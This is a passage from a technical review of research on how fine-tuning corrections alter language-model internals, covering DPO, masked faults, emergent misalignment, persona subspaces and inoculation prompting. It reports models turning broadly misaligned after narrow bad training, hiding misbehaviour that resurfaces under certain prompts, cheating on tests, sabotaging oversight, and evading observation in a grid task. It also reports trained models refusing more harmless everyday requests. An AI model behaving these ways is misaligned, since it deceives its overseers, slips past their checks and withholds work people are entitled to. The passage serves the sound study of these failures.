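| Plain fine-tuning | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Retraining only the last layer | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

The fine-tuned network was 75.7% accurate on clean photographs, so testing it only on those would have revealed no problem. With a box in the wrong place, accuracy fell to 23.6%. Training on clean photographs could not correct this. When there is no box, a network that follows boxes gives the same answers as one that ignores them, so training has no error to correct.

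The paper's title refers to *mode connectivity*, which concerns the error of networks whose weights lie between those of two trained networks. Two networks are linearly connected if the error at every point on the straight line between their weights is no higher than the corresponding weighted average of their errors. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that networks without such a connection use different mechanisms. They prove this for a simplified network and support it with experiments on larger ones.

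With small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned networks stayed linearly connected to the originals and still relied on the box. A large learning rate ended both the connection and the reliance, but it can also destroy useful features. Fine-tuning also changed the mechanism when every photograph in the original training had contained a box. Those networks had learned to use only the box, so they had to learn a new mechanism to classify photographs without one. A network that relies on a cue only some of the time can be harder to correct, because it can already classify examples without the cue.

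The researchers' own method, in the last row of the table, pushes the network towards weights with no linear connection to the old ones. It also makes the network represent each category similarly with and without the box. This nearly eliminated reliance on the box here but worked less well on a harder set with 100 categories. The method requires examples with and without the cue, so the developer must already know what the cue is.

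### How preference training reduces toxicity

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed account of what happens inside a language model when preference training makes it less abusive. The researchers used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters, to prefer non-toxic continuations to toxic ones.

Their explanation starts from the fact that an MLP block's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons:

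$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i.$$

Neuron $i$ always writes in the same direction $v_i$, and its activation $m_i$ sets how strongly it does so on a given input. Some of these directions make insults and swear words more probable. On 1,199 prompts likely to elicit toxic text, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic directions hardly changed, but the neurons that write them became less active because small changes across many layers had shifted the residual stream away from the inputs that activate them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, and showed that the same neurons could still produce such text in the trained model.

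In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether the quieter neurons explained the whole improvement. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. If the first account were complete, this should have lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did. In GPT-2 medium, the model the first account relied on, it produced 24% of DPO's reduction. In three larger models, it produced 16.5% (Mistral-7B), 3.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 2.5% (Gemma-2-2B).

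Most of DPO's effect came from small activation shifts across all the MLP neurons. The shifts in 52% to 58% of neurons moved the model away from toxicity, and the rest moved it towards toxicity. Overall, toxicity fell. The researchers sorted the helpful neurons into four groups and copied their new activations into the original models. Toxicity then fell further than with DPO in two models and slightly less in the other two. The four groups include every neuron whose change was helpful, so the result confirms that the effect is widely spread but doesn't identify a compact mechanism.

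Yang and colleagues interpret the pattern as a thin mask that a small disruption anywhere in the network might break. They may be right, but their patching experiments locate the change without measuring how easily toxicity would return. Small weight changes also don't prove that a correction is superficial. In GPT-2 medium, toxicity fell by more than half after DPO, even though the weights before and after had a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the same direction).

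The later paper *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that DPO teaches a model how to behave but not what to believe, because it moves the activations in nearly the same direction whatever the prompt. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the shifts for most prompts had cosine similarities above 0.9 with the average shift, and subtracting that average nearly restored the original behaviour.

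Part of the argument is mathematical. If $h$ is the final activation, the gap between the scores of a preferred and a rejected next token is $h \cdot (e^+ - e^-)$, where $e^+$ and $e^-$ are the vectors the model uses to score the two tokens. DPO therefore pushes $h$ towards $e^+ - e^-$. But *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that this alone does not imply a common direction, because different examples involve different pairs of tokens, and that the formula is exact only where the two answers first diverge. The case for a single direction therefore depends on measurements from one family of models. Even if other models show the same common shift near the output, DPO could also have made other changes earlier in the network.

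### The size of an update and its effect

In the tutoring study *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (October 2026) investigated which parts of a model a correction had changed. They had models plan five activities for a described student, with five decisions per activity, such as how much support to give. An index based on theories of learning scored each decision separately. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B with LoRA on 589 cases, using the highest-scoring option for every decision as the target.

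The index scored each activity as if the student never made progress, so the best option for one activity was the best for all five. The corrected model therefore repeated its choices across the activities in every plan. On 30 cases where the original tutor had scored worst, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, but ratings from trained educators who did not know which plans had changed fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Part of this drop may come from the activity descriptions, since 748 of 750 were exact copies of phrases in the training data.

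The researchers then measured how the weight changes were distributed. If $\Delta W_m$ is the change to matrix $m$, its *energy* $\lVert \Delta W_m \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared changes to all its weights. The output layer, which turns the final activations into a score for each possible token, had a share of

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W_{\text{out}} \rVert^2}{\sum_m \lVert \Delta W_m \rVert^2}.$$

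That share was between 75% and 93%, depending on the rank of the LoRA add-on. The output layer's large size does not explain the result, because its update was also 18 to 30 times larger per weight than any other layer's.

Four other corrections each changed only one of the five decisions and kept the original tutor's varied choices for the rest, so the model could not satisfy them by repeating one option. The output layer's share was 66% to 80% for three of them and 41% for the fourth, compared with 89% for the first correction at the same rank. The researchers conclude that training changes more of the inner computation when a simple edit to the output cannot produce the right answers.

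This is plausible, but the comparison is weak. They trained each version only once, and the correction with the 41% share had just 52 examples, while the others had between 150 and 589. The output edit can also depend on context, although they describe it as independent. It changes the token scores by $\Delta W_{\text{out}}\,h$, and the final activations $h$ can still carry information about the student. The corrected model chose different options for different students in four of the five decisions, and gave all 200 new students the same option in the other.

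A component's share of the update can also differ from its share of the effect on the output. Suppose a network's output is $10u + v$, and training raises $u$ by 0.1 and $v$ by 0.3. The squared changes are 0.01 and 0.09, so $v$ accounts for 90% of the total squared change. But the change in $u$ raises the output by 1 and the change in $v$ raises it by 0.3, so $u$ accounts for 77% of the effect. Similarly, later layers can amplify a small change in an early layer, and a large change may have no effect if the inputs never activate the changed weights.

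Researchers could measure the effect directly by restoring the original output layer while keeping the other changes, then doing the reverse, and seeing which model still repeats its choices. The tutoring study did not include this test. The copied phrases are separate evidence that the model had memorized its targets, but they do not show which layers produced the repetition.

### When a mask is good enough

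A fault left in place may not matter if the corrected model reliably gives the right answers. If the dose model converted the weight to pounds and later undid the conversion, a hospital would lose nothing as long as it used the model only for drugs with a rate per kilogram and never retrained it. Sometimes masking a fault is even better than removing it, because a model that has lost all knowledge of abusive language can't help a moderator recognize it.

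The objection holds when the weights stay fixed, the inputs resemble those used to test the correction, and no other task depends on the masked mechanism. All three conditions rarely hold for a general-purpose language model. Developers keep training it, users ask it about almost anything, and its mechanisms serve many tasks. Someone might ask the dose model for the patient's weight and get 44.

#### Later training

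Further training can accidentally undo a correction that only masks an ability. Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model on a seemingly unrelated task could remove its safety wrapper if the task uses the masked ability. Their networks needed some training data that rewarded the old skill to recover it, so further training won't necessarily bring it back.

A correction that masks a fault can also stop working while it remains in the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) studied models whose weights had been edited to suppress a behaviour by changing the strength of one direction in the activations. In some cases, later fine-tuning brought much of the behaviour back, yet on average it reversed only 0.4% of the edit, and never more than 2%. The behaviour had returned by another route, so a developer who checked only the edited weights would have thought the correction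 still worked.

#### Unfamiliar inputs

A mask may also fail on inputs that do not trigger it. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training makes small changes to MLP weights, and that these changes act mainly on inputs the model represents as unsafe. The protection therefore depends on the model recognizing unsafe inputs.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested a correction of this kind on GPT-4o. They first trained the model to write insecure code, which also makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 helpful, harmless answers, and the misbehaviour almost disappeared on the usual test questions. When they asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers like code, it misbehaved about ten times as often. The usual test would have missed this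 remaining misbehaviour, though it appeared in only 0.41% of answers.

Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training hid much more of the misbehaviour. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code, the model misbehaved in fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the ordinary questions, but in 22.3% when told to format its answers like code. More generally, penalizing the misbehaviour that developers detect can make it harder to detect instead of rarer.

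#### Later repairs

A mask can also interfere with a proper repair. Suppose someone later discovers that the dose model converts weights to pounds, and corrects only that step. The model now multiplies 20 by 15 to get 300, still divides by 2.2, and outputs 136 mg. Training on final doses would not gradually produce the repair either, because it reinforces two errors that cancel out.

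## Narrow corrections that change shared traits

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's language models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant for answers in the style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks, and in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

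The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them.

A simple change could produce this pattern. A model gives each possible next token a score $s$, and the token's probability is proportional to $e^s$. If training adds a fixed amount $b$ to the score of "goblin" whatever the instructions, the probability of this rare word grows by a factor of about $e^b$. With $b = 0.7$, mentions roughly double in both settings, although the absolute increase is much larger where the word was already more common. OpenAI published no analysis of the model's internals, so this is only one possible cause.

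OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain creature words. The model then uses these words more often in the answers it generates during training. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the words even more common. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

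Supervised training strengthens only what is more common in the examples than in the model's own answers, so the loop can occur only if creature words are overrepresented in the reused answers. That could happen if many of those answers earned high rewards or came from the Nerdy setting.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then added an instruction against the habit to Codex, its coding tool, which masks the habit without changing the weights.

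### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Narrow training can also change how safe a model's answers are. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

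Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the reported rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6% on a wider set of 48. As a control, they also presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared.

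In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance. The model received only a score for each answer, yet it began to misbehave on unrelated questions. The researchers rewarded bad answers deliberately, so this was not a correction in the usual sense, but a developer with a faulty grader could give a model similar training by accident. Not every bad reward has this effect. After a model had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

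### Two explanations for the spread

Nadaf contrasts two explanations. In the first, the model treats the training data as evidence about what kind of author wrote it. Someone who puts security flaws into code without mentioning them is also more likely to give harmful advice on other subjects. If the model uses one internal representation of the author for everything it writes, changing that representation affects its answers on every subject.

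A small calculation shows why the educational control would matter. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the author is malicious, and a malicious author is three times as likely as an honest one to write each flawed example. After ten examples, the odds are

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 3^{10} \approx 596 \text{ to } 1.$$

If the request asks for flawed code to use in a class, an honest author would write it too. Each example then multiplies the odds by 1 instead of 3, so they stay at 1 to 99. The numbers are invented, and gradient descent does not do this calculation explicitly, but training could have a similar effect.

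The second explanation is that the spread is a by-product of optimization. The updates that teach the narrow task also alter directions in the network that support other behaviours. As with edited facts, a small update that makes one answer more probable also makes another more probable if the gradients for the two answers point in similar directions.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for this overlap in two models fine-tuned on insecure code. They compared the gradients of the models' harmful answers to ordinary questions with the gradients of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. For a randomly chosen pair of insecure and secure programs, the insecure program's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful answers 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, where chance is 50%. These results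 show an overlap, but both models were already misaligned when the researchers measured it, so fine-tuning may have created some of it.

The two explanations are related, because many behaviours share a representation of the author, and training would change that representation through gradient descent. The remaining dispute is whether the spread occurs mainly through one such representation that existed before fine-tuning, or through many unrelated overlaps.

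Some direct evidence supports the first possibility. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into separate features, to look for features that had become more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly affected misbehaviour. The strongest corresponded to what they call a "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the misalignment. Some o3-mini models trained to give bad answers also mentioned personas such as a "bad boy" in their written reasoning.

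### Removing a persona during training

Wang and colleagues chose their features by comparing models before and after the bad training. Nadaf instead identified a set of directions before any such training, then tested whether misalignment depended on them. Nadaf used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters.

The model first wrote answers under a neutral prompt. It then read each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations on its words came from the prompt, mainly from its description of the writer. Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and for each subject kept the four directions that best captured the difference, which together define a *subspace*. On a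 scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

For the main experiment, Nadaf built a similar persona subspace at each of three middle layers and fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. If the columns of $Q$ are the persona directions at a layer and $h$ is the residual stream there, the intervention replaced $h$ with

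$$h - QQ^{\top}h$$

at every step of training. This removes the part of the activations that lies in the persona subspace and leaves the rest alone. Nadaf switched the intervention off before testing, so the results show what the weights had learned without it. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model rated as misaligned but coherent, in this experiment and several related ones.

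| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Persona removed from activations during training | 0.0 | 27.7 with no intervention; 27.5 with a random subspace removed |
| Persona removed from the weight gradient | 26.6 | 26.7 with no filter |
| Only the persona part of the gradient kept | 11.5 | 26.7 with no filter |
| Persona removed from activations after training | 17.7 | 27.9 with no intervention; 28.2 with a random subspace removed |
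| Persona added to the original model, at the highest usable strength | 45.4 | 0.0 with a random direction added |

Removing the persona from the activations during training prevented the broad misbehaviour entirely, and adding the persona to a model with no bad training produced the misbehaviour. Removing the persona from the misaligned model after training eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers. Either the trained model had other mechanisms that produced the same behaviour, or the intervention was weaker at that stage.

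Filtering the weight gradient had almost no effect. The filter stopped two kinds of weight matrix from learning to write directly into the persona subspace, but they could still learn to write in other directions, which later layers may have converted into the same persona signal. Nadaf trained seven kinds of matrix in the activation experiments and only two in the gradient experiments, so each result can be compared only with its own control. Still, finding a trait in a model's activations did not identify the weight changes that produced it. Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch between where a model recalls a fact and where an edit works best.

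#### Editing the weights afterwards

Nadaf also tried three ways to find and remove the persona after training, but none removed the misaligned tendency. One subtracted the persona component from the weight change that fine-tuning made. This component was only 0.3% of the change, and removing it did not make the model less misaligned.

Another edit stopped the model's matrices from writing into the persona subspace. Nadaf then added increasing amounts of the persona to the activations to see how much it took to bring back the preference for misaligned answers. The edited model needed no more than the unedited one. About 97% of the persona signal had also re-formed in the directions the edit was supposed to have cleared.

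All three edits translated the persona directions into weights in the same simple way, so a better translation might succeed. Nadaf also measured the results by the probabilities the model gave to prepared answers, because there were no judged answers from the edited models.

#### Costs and limits

The successful intervention also removed the behaviour that the training was meant to teach. Nadaf had required that the rate of reckless financial advice fall by no more than 5 percentage points, but it fell from 90.2% to zero. This may be unavoidable, because reckless financial advice is an instance of the broader trait. The intervention may also have stopped the model from learning to write as any bad character. The measurements don't show whether it did, because the narrow and broad scores both come from the same alignment rating, and anything that improves that rating across the board will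 lower both.

The random subspace was a useful but imperfect control. It had as many directions as the persona subspace, but the model used them much less. Removing other heavily used directions might also have prevented misalignment, but Nadaf did not test this. All the experiments used one model. The persona came from a version that had already gone through safety training, so it is unclear whether pre-training or later training created the persona.

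Nadaf did not reproduce the contrast between insecure and educational code in judged answers. The model gave misaligned answers to between 1.8% and 5.2% of questions after training on insecure code, and to between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the same code with the educational explanation.

The expected difference appeared only in a finer measurement. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the probability of prepared misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. For 69% of the prompt groups, the step on insecure code favoured the misaligned answers more than the step on educational code did. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two steps shared, and a first step on harmless chat favoured the misaligned answers even more than the step on insecure code did.

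Nadaf takes the results as evidence that the model infers who wrote its training data, in addition to a general drift that any fine-tuning causes. The removal and injection experiments show that a shared representation existed before training and that the broad misbehaviour depended on it in this model. They don't show that the model changed this representation by inferring who wrote the data. The educational control was the best evidence for that inference, but its effect here was tiny.

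### How far the shared trait extends

If bad training on different subjects changes the same trait, the resulting models might also depend on the same components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested this on three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how strongly each head's output moved the activations in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions.

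They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output from the original model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The effects are large, but each figure comes from only nine prompts. The three training sets are also similar, since all consist of people asking for advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), suggests that this similarity matters. When they rewrote advice as programming tasks, or the reverse, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

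Li and colleagues also found that misaligned versions of the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo-3.1 do not all share one direction associated with misalignment. The directions from medical and financial training had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical training and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%.

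Li and colleagues propose that the misbehaviour spreads mainly to prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73. They grouped similarly distant prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so the relationship for individual prompts is probably weaker. When they told the original models to act evil, harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance.

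They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. The evidence counts against a uniform switch, but the same pattern would also appear if training strengthened a persona more on some kinds of prompt than on others.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), likewise found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predict how harmful its answer will be afterwards, explaining 20% to 50% of the variation. The researchers also looked for a way to teach a model the narrow task without the broad misbehaviour, training it on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. In general, misalignment increased as the model fitted the training data better, and no schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model with an equally good fit. They varied only the schedule, so other changes to the training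 might still teach the task without the misbehaviour.

One of their comparisons shows that bad examples are not the only cause of the spread. They fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. This fits Nadaf's finding that even harmless chat moves the model slightly towards misaligned answers.

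#### Measuring separate behaviours

Most studies reduce the misbehaviour to one rate, which can't show whether a single trait has changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions from the same subject as the training data. If a behaviour's rate was $r$ before training and $r'$ afterwards, its score was

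$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always shows the behaviour.

Susceptibility varied widely between models, with average scores of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers suspect that Qwen scored low because of its unusual architecture, since their LoRA add-ons changed the attention blocks in only 16 of its 64 layers. Part of Ministral's high score may be due to lost ability, as its results on ordinary tests fell by nearly 7 percentage points.

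The usual eight questions were a reasonable measure of how much a model had changed overall, correlating at 0.84 with the average score, but a much worse measure of which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average rate of zero on the usual questions across the eight models, but still raised the score for discrimination by 0.18.

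This is more consistent with a shared tendency that shows up differently depending on the training data than with a single trait that training strengthens or weakens. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Good behaviour also spreads

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (OpenAI, June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues asked whether rewarding good behaviour in one subject would improve behaviour in others. They trained two models with the same amount of computation and identical data for 95% of the training. For the other 5%, one model received ordinary training data, while the other received health conversations with rewards for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction.

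The second model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Fourteen of these improvements were statistically significant, and so was one decline. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on a general test of misalignment rose from 0.840 to 0.877, but this difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also trained a model on conversations from 12 subject areas with the same kind of rewards. It did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 tests. When they rewarded general helpfulness on the same conversations instead, none of the ten tests they checked improved significantly, whereas seven had improved with the original rewards. The improvement therefore depended on the original rewards.

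The health training covered a narrow subject but rewarded a broad behaviour. A model that learns to admit uncertainty about a medical study may have learned something that applies directly to reporting on a coding task. It would be more surprising if training on a single medical fact had reduced cheating. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their tests may share deeper features with the training data, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. They did not examine the model's activations, so it isn't known whether the improvement involves anything like Nadaf's persona subspace.

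Some of the wider effects of the training were unwelcome. The model trained on 12 subjects refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the comparison model. On alignment tests, where refusal is sometimes right, its refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. Refusals don't explain most of the gains, though. On questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

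### When spread is a fault

A correction should spread to other answers when they are wrong for the same reason. Suppose a model invents sources in its medical answers because it has a general tendency to invent sources. A proper repair would fix that tendency, which would also improve the model's legal and historical answers.

The way to tell welcome spread from a misplaced correction is to check what the model did before. Let $c(x)$ be the answer after the correction, with $b(x)$ again the old answer and $y^*(x)$ the right one. Outside the corrected cases, spread is welcome where

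$$b(x) \neq y^*(x) \quad \text{and} \quad c(x) = y^*(x),$$

and it is a fault where

$$b(x) = y^*(x) \quad \text{and} \quad c(x) \neq y^*(x).$$

By this test, the reduction in cheating after the health training is welcome, because the comparison model often cheated on the same tasks. Extra refusals of harmless everyday requests are a fault, because those requests already got good answers. Both changes came from rewarding beneficial traits, so one cannot classify a whole training run as good or bad generalization. Emergent misalignment is almost entirely harmful, because the original model usually answered the unrelated questions acceptably and the training data contained no improvement that could carry over.

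Whether an answer is right also depends on what the person giving the correction intended. For example, "That was too formal" could apply to some emails or to all of them.

Style is harder to judge because many answers are acceptable. One goblin in an explanation does no harm, so a reviewer comparing old and new answers one at a time might not notice that the model mentions such creatures too often. To catch this, a developer has to compare how often these words appear before and after training, including in settings where the reward never applied.

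## Ways to direct a correction at the intended mechanism

A developer who knows something about a fault can steer the correction by training only selected layers or by scoring each step of an answer separately. The developer can also limit changes to answers on prompts the feedback doesn't cover, as C3PO does, or remove a persona from the activations during training. The table compares five other methods by what they let the developer control.

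| Method | What the developer controls | What the developer must know | Main cost | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Which weights each example can change | Which examples involve the unwanted ability | Some loss of other abilities | A changed mechanism, in small models |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompt that accompanies the unwanted trait in training | How to describe the trait | The wanted trait may weaken, and certain prompts can bring the unwanted one back | Mostly changed behaviour |
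| Penalties | The reward for cheating | How to detect cheating | Checks on every answer during training | Changed behaviour |
| Filtering | Which examples the model trains on | Which examples contain cheating | One check of the whole training set | Changed behaviour |
| Separating examples | Which rules fit the training data | The candidate faults and the right answers | Extra examples | Changed behaviour |

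### Choosing which weights an example can change

In ordinary backpropagation, an example changes the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in proportion to $\delta_j z_i$, the blame at unit $j$ times the activation of unit $i$. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the blame by a mask $m_j(x)$ that the developer chooses for each example $x$:

$$\Delta w_{ji} = -\eta\, m_j(x)\,\delta_j\, z_i.$$

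With a mask of 1, the weight learns as usual. With a mask of 0, it learns nothing from that example, and no blame passes back through unit $j$ to earlier weights. To do this in practice, the program replaces each activation $a_j$ with

$$m_j(x)\,a_j + \big(1 - m_j(x)\big)\,\mathrm{sg}(a_j),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) keeps the number but treats it as a constant when the gradients are calculated. The two terms always add up to $a_j$, so the mask affects what the network learns from an example without affecting its answer.

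Freezing a layer stops every example from changing it, but a mask can block changes from some examples and not others. In the two-weight network, a mask could let examples of the first task change only $w_1$ while examples of the second task could still change $w_2$.

Cloud and colleagues used routing to confine knowledge of virology to one part of a 0.7-billion-parameter language model. They chose 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", and directed what the model learned from them to 80 MLP dimensions in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those dimensions and briefly trained the rest of the model on general text to repair the damage. They then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the model on two texts from a collection about hazardous biology.

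The prediction error on the biology texts stayed 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 on general text. This means the typical probability of the right next token was about 17% lower on the biology texts but only 3% lower on general text. When the researchers excluded the 20 chosen tokens, the error on the biology texts was still 0.171 higher, so the deletion had removed more than the ability to predict those tokens.

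The researchers call this wider effect *absorption*. Once the chosen neurons have learned about viruses, they also help the model predict related words. That leaves less error for other neurons to learn from, so related knowledge collects in the chosen ones. This is useful because developers can rarely label every relevant example. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, routing removed knowledge about forests better than discarding the labelled forest stories did when some forest stories were unlabelled. Discarding the stories held up best against retraining if all of them were labelled. Routing also made the model worse at other stories.

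A reinforcement learning experiment compared routing with ordinary rewards. An agent moved around a small grid and could finish at a diamond, which the researchers wanted, or a ghost, which they did not. The training program could tell the two apart only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were under observation. When the researchers simply penalized the ghosts they could observe, the agent learned to avoid those and seek out nearby unobserved ghosts instead.

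With routing, observed visits to diamonds changed one part of the network and observed visits to ghosts changed another. The researchers then used only the diamond part. With 5% of squares observed, the resulting agent did about as well as the others with six times as much observation.

The deletion and retraining tests are better evidence that a mechanism changed than answers alone. But the networks were small, and the results depended heavily on the choice of data, region and mask. Routing also began before the language models had learned the unwanted knowledge, while a correction usually comes after.

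### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

*Inoculation prompting* uses the training prompt to control what a model learns, rather than controlling the weights directly. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model carried both habits over to unrelated requests. They then put "You always speak in Spanish." before every training example and removed the sentence for testing. The model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When they asked for capitals during training instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

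This fits the rule that supervised training strengthens only what is more common in the examples than in the model's own answers to the same prompts. Suppose every example is in Spanish and in capitals, and the model already answers in Spanish 95% of the time when told to, but almost never uses capitals. The push towards Spanish is then 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, while the push towards capitals is close to 1. Because the prompt already produces Spanish answers, training does little to make Spanish a default.

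Further experiments support this explanation. Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob." then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association between Alice and writing in capitals had a weaker effect.

It also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, on cheating, and on unusual tastes in art and music. In all three cases, the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." greatly reduced broad misbehaviour, while the models still learned the narrow task. For insecure code, a longer prompt stating that the model's code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a closely matched prompt that did not mention errors had no such effect.

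*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) combined the method with pre-training on data chosen to encourage good behaviour. It tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters each, two of which had received this pre-training. Inoculation lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%. The reduction was about the same in all three models, so the two methods did not interfere.

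Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) studied reward hacking. The researchers trained a small model on programs that passed a visible test by returning its expected answer. During training, they prompted the model to write code that would work on that test and fail on everything else. With two of the four prompts they tried, the model later solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheating solution. The researchers think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the examples without adopting the cheating.

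The results depended on the wording of the prompt. In an experiment on sycophancy, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

Anthropic has used the method in reinforcement learning for its own models. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. However, in reinforcement learning the prompt also affects which answers the model generates, so asking for cheating can lead the model to explore more ways to cheat.

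The method also fails when no prompt can produce the trait, for example because the model refuses. Riché and colleagues therefore replaced the prompt with a LoRA add-on. They first train one add-on, $B_u A_u$, on the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze it and train a second add-on, $BA$, on the task:

$$W_{\text{training}} = W + \gamma B_u A_u + \gamma BA, \qquad W_{\text{final}} = W + \gamma BA.$$

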